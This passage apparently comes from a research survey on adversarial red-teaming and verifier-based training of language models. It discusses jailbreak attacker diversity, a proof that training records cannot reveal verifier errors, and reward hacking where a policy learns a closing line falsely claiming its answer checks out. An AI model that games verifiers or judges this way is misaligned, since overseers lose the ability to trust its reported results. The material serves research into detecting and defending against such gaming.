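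A strong attacker that keeps learning can still try too few strategies. The attackers that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained settled on a handful of framings, and two methods for varying their wording did not restore the variety of strategies. This may be why "Do Anything Now" prompts still succeeded 24 percent of the time even after training against the larger attacker. Pahwa and colleagues trained four attackers and four defenders at once. Every 50 rounds, they replaced the weakest with an altered copy of a better one or a blend of two, using a ranking that favoured unusual strategies. Without these measures, the average number of concealment types the attackers covered, out of six, fell from 5.4 to 3.2, and the reviewers lost 1.2 points of accuracy on unfamiliar applications.

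### What a training record cannot show

One might hope to avoid attackers and simply watch the training for signs of trouble. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a limit on how much this can reveal. Let $p$ be the share of the policy's solutions that the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of those accepted solutions that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct solution, the share of all solutions that are correct is

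$$p\,(1-q).$$

The training record shows $p$ but not $q$. Suppose the verifier accepts only two kinds of solution that the policy writes, A and B.

| Share of solutions (%) | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Solution A, accepted | 20 | 70 |
| Solution B, accepted | 20 | 10 |
| Rejected | 60 | 20 |
| Total accepted (the average reward) | 40 | 80 |
| Correct, if A and B are both right | 40 | 80 |
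| Correct, if only A is right | 20 | 70 |
| Correct, if only B is right | 20 | 10 |

In the last case, $q$ rises from 0.5 to 0.875, so correctness halves while the reward doubles. But the record is the same in all three cases, because the verifier's decisions do not depend on which solutions are correct.

Moya and colleagues prove that this holds even if the record contains every prompt, response, verdict, parameter and gradient. A monitor that uses only the record raises the alarm equally often whether or not the accepted solutions include errors. No adjustment to training that relies on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct solutions, because an adjustment that works when A is right has the opposite effect when B is right. The KL penalty has the same limitation.

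This result is for the worst case, where the accepted solutions could be labelled in any way, however absurd. A mathematician who reads solutions A and B could probably tell which is right, but would be using knowledge that did not come from the verifier. A monitor that knows some mathematics may also do well in practice, but this is not guaranteed.

Moya and colleagues propose supplying the missing information by auditing some of the accepted solutions to check whether they are correct. They use the audit results to derive a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and correct solutions more likely, as long as it outweighs the verifier's opposing effect. In their language-model experiment, correctness fell while the verifier's reward rose, and the correction reversed the fall.

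The proof covers a verifier that stays fixed during training. The reasoning seems to extend to a verifier that retrains on its own verdicts or on the policy's majority answers, because neither adds independent information about which solutions are right. In a prover-verifier game, the answer key adds that information in every round, but only for problems that have a key.

### When both sides settle on the same exploit

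Wang and colleagues argue that updating the verifier can even make reward hacking more stable. They list the mutual adaptation of policy and evaluator as one of three causes of reward hacking. In their view, the two often converge on shared blind spots instead of removing them, and the policy learns to game the evaluator.

This could happen with the closing line that claims an answer checks out, if the verifier were trained on its own verdicts. The policy would keep writing the line because it earned reward, and the verifier would keep accepting answers that contain it because its own verdicts had labeled them correct.

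A sneaky prover with an answer key would break this arrangement, because competition would expose the line and the key would ensure that it counted as an error. Without a reliable answer key, a sneaky prover is much less useful, because the same line may fool whoever judges whether its attack succeeded.

The one-at-a-time judge in the experiments by Paulus and colleagues may be a real example. Both the attacker and the defender appeared to earn higher rewards on validation prompts with this judge than with one that compared two responses. Yet on HarmBench, attacks succeeded about three times as often against the defender trained with the one-at-a-time judge. The reward levels are not strictly comparable because they came from different judges. Paulus and colleagues think the models found the one-at-a-time judge easier to exploit.

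What the defender learns also depends on how the attacker is rewarded. Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker for getting the defender to comply with a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. If the attacker's reward were simply the opposite of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, and the defender would learn little about real attacks.

Grounding is strongest when a program can test the outcome directly. In the code-review experiment, an attacker that plants a weakness is rewarded only if the changed program builds, passes its tests, does the required job and is successfully exploited in an isolated container. Pahwa and colleagues compared this test with a static check, which judges the code without running it. The static check flagged 18.3 percent of the changes that no exploit could trigger and missed 4.6 percent of those that an exploit did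 trigger. An attacker rewarded by the static check could have learned to write code that looked dangerous but could not be exploited.

Running the code still reveals only weaknesses that someone has written a test for. Each exploit test covers one known class of weakness, so a weakness that builds up over several separate changes affects neither the reward nor the measured accuracy. The guard experiment has weaker grounding because a frozen classifier labels the chatbot's answers as harmful or not. If the classifier misses some kind of harmful answer, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it, and the guard isn't trained against the prompts that elicit it.
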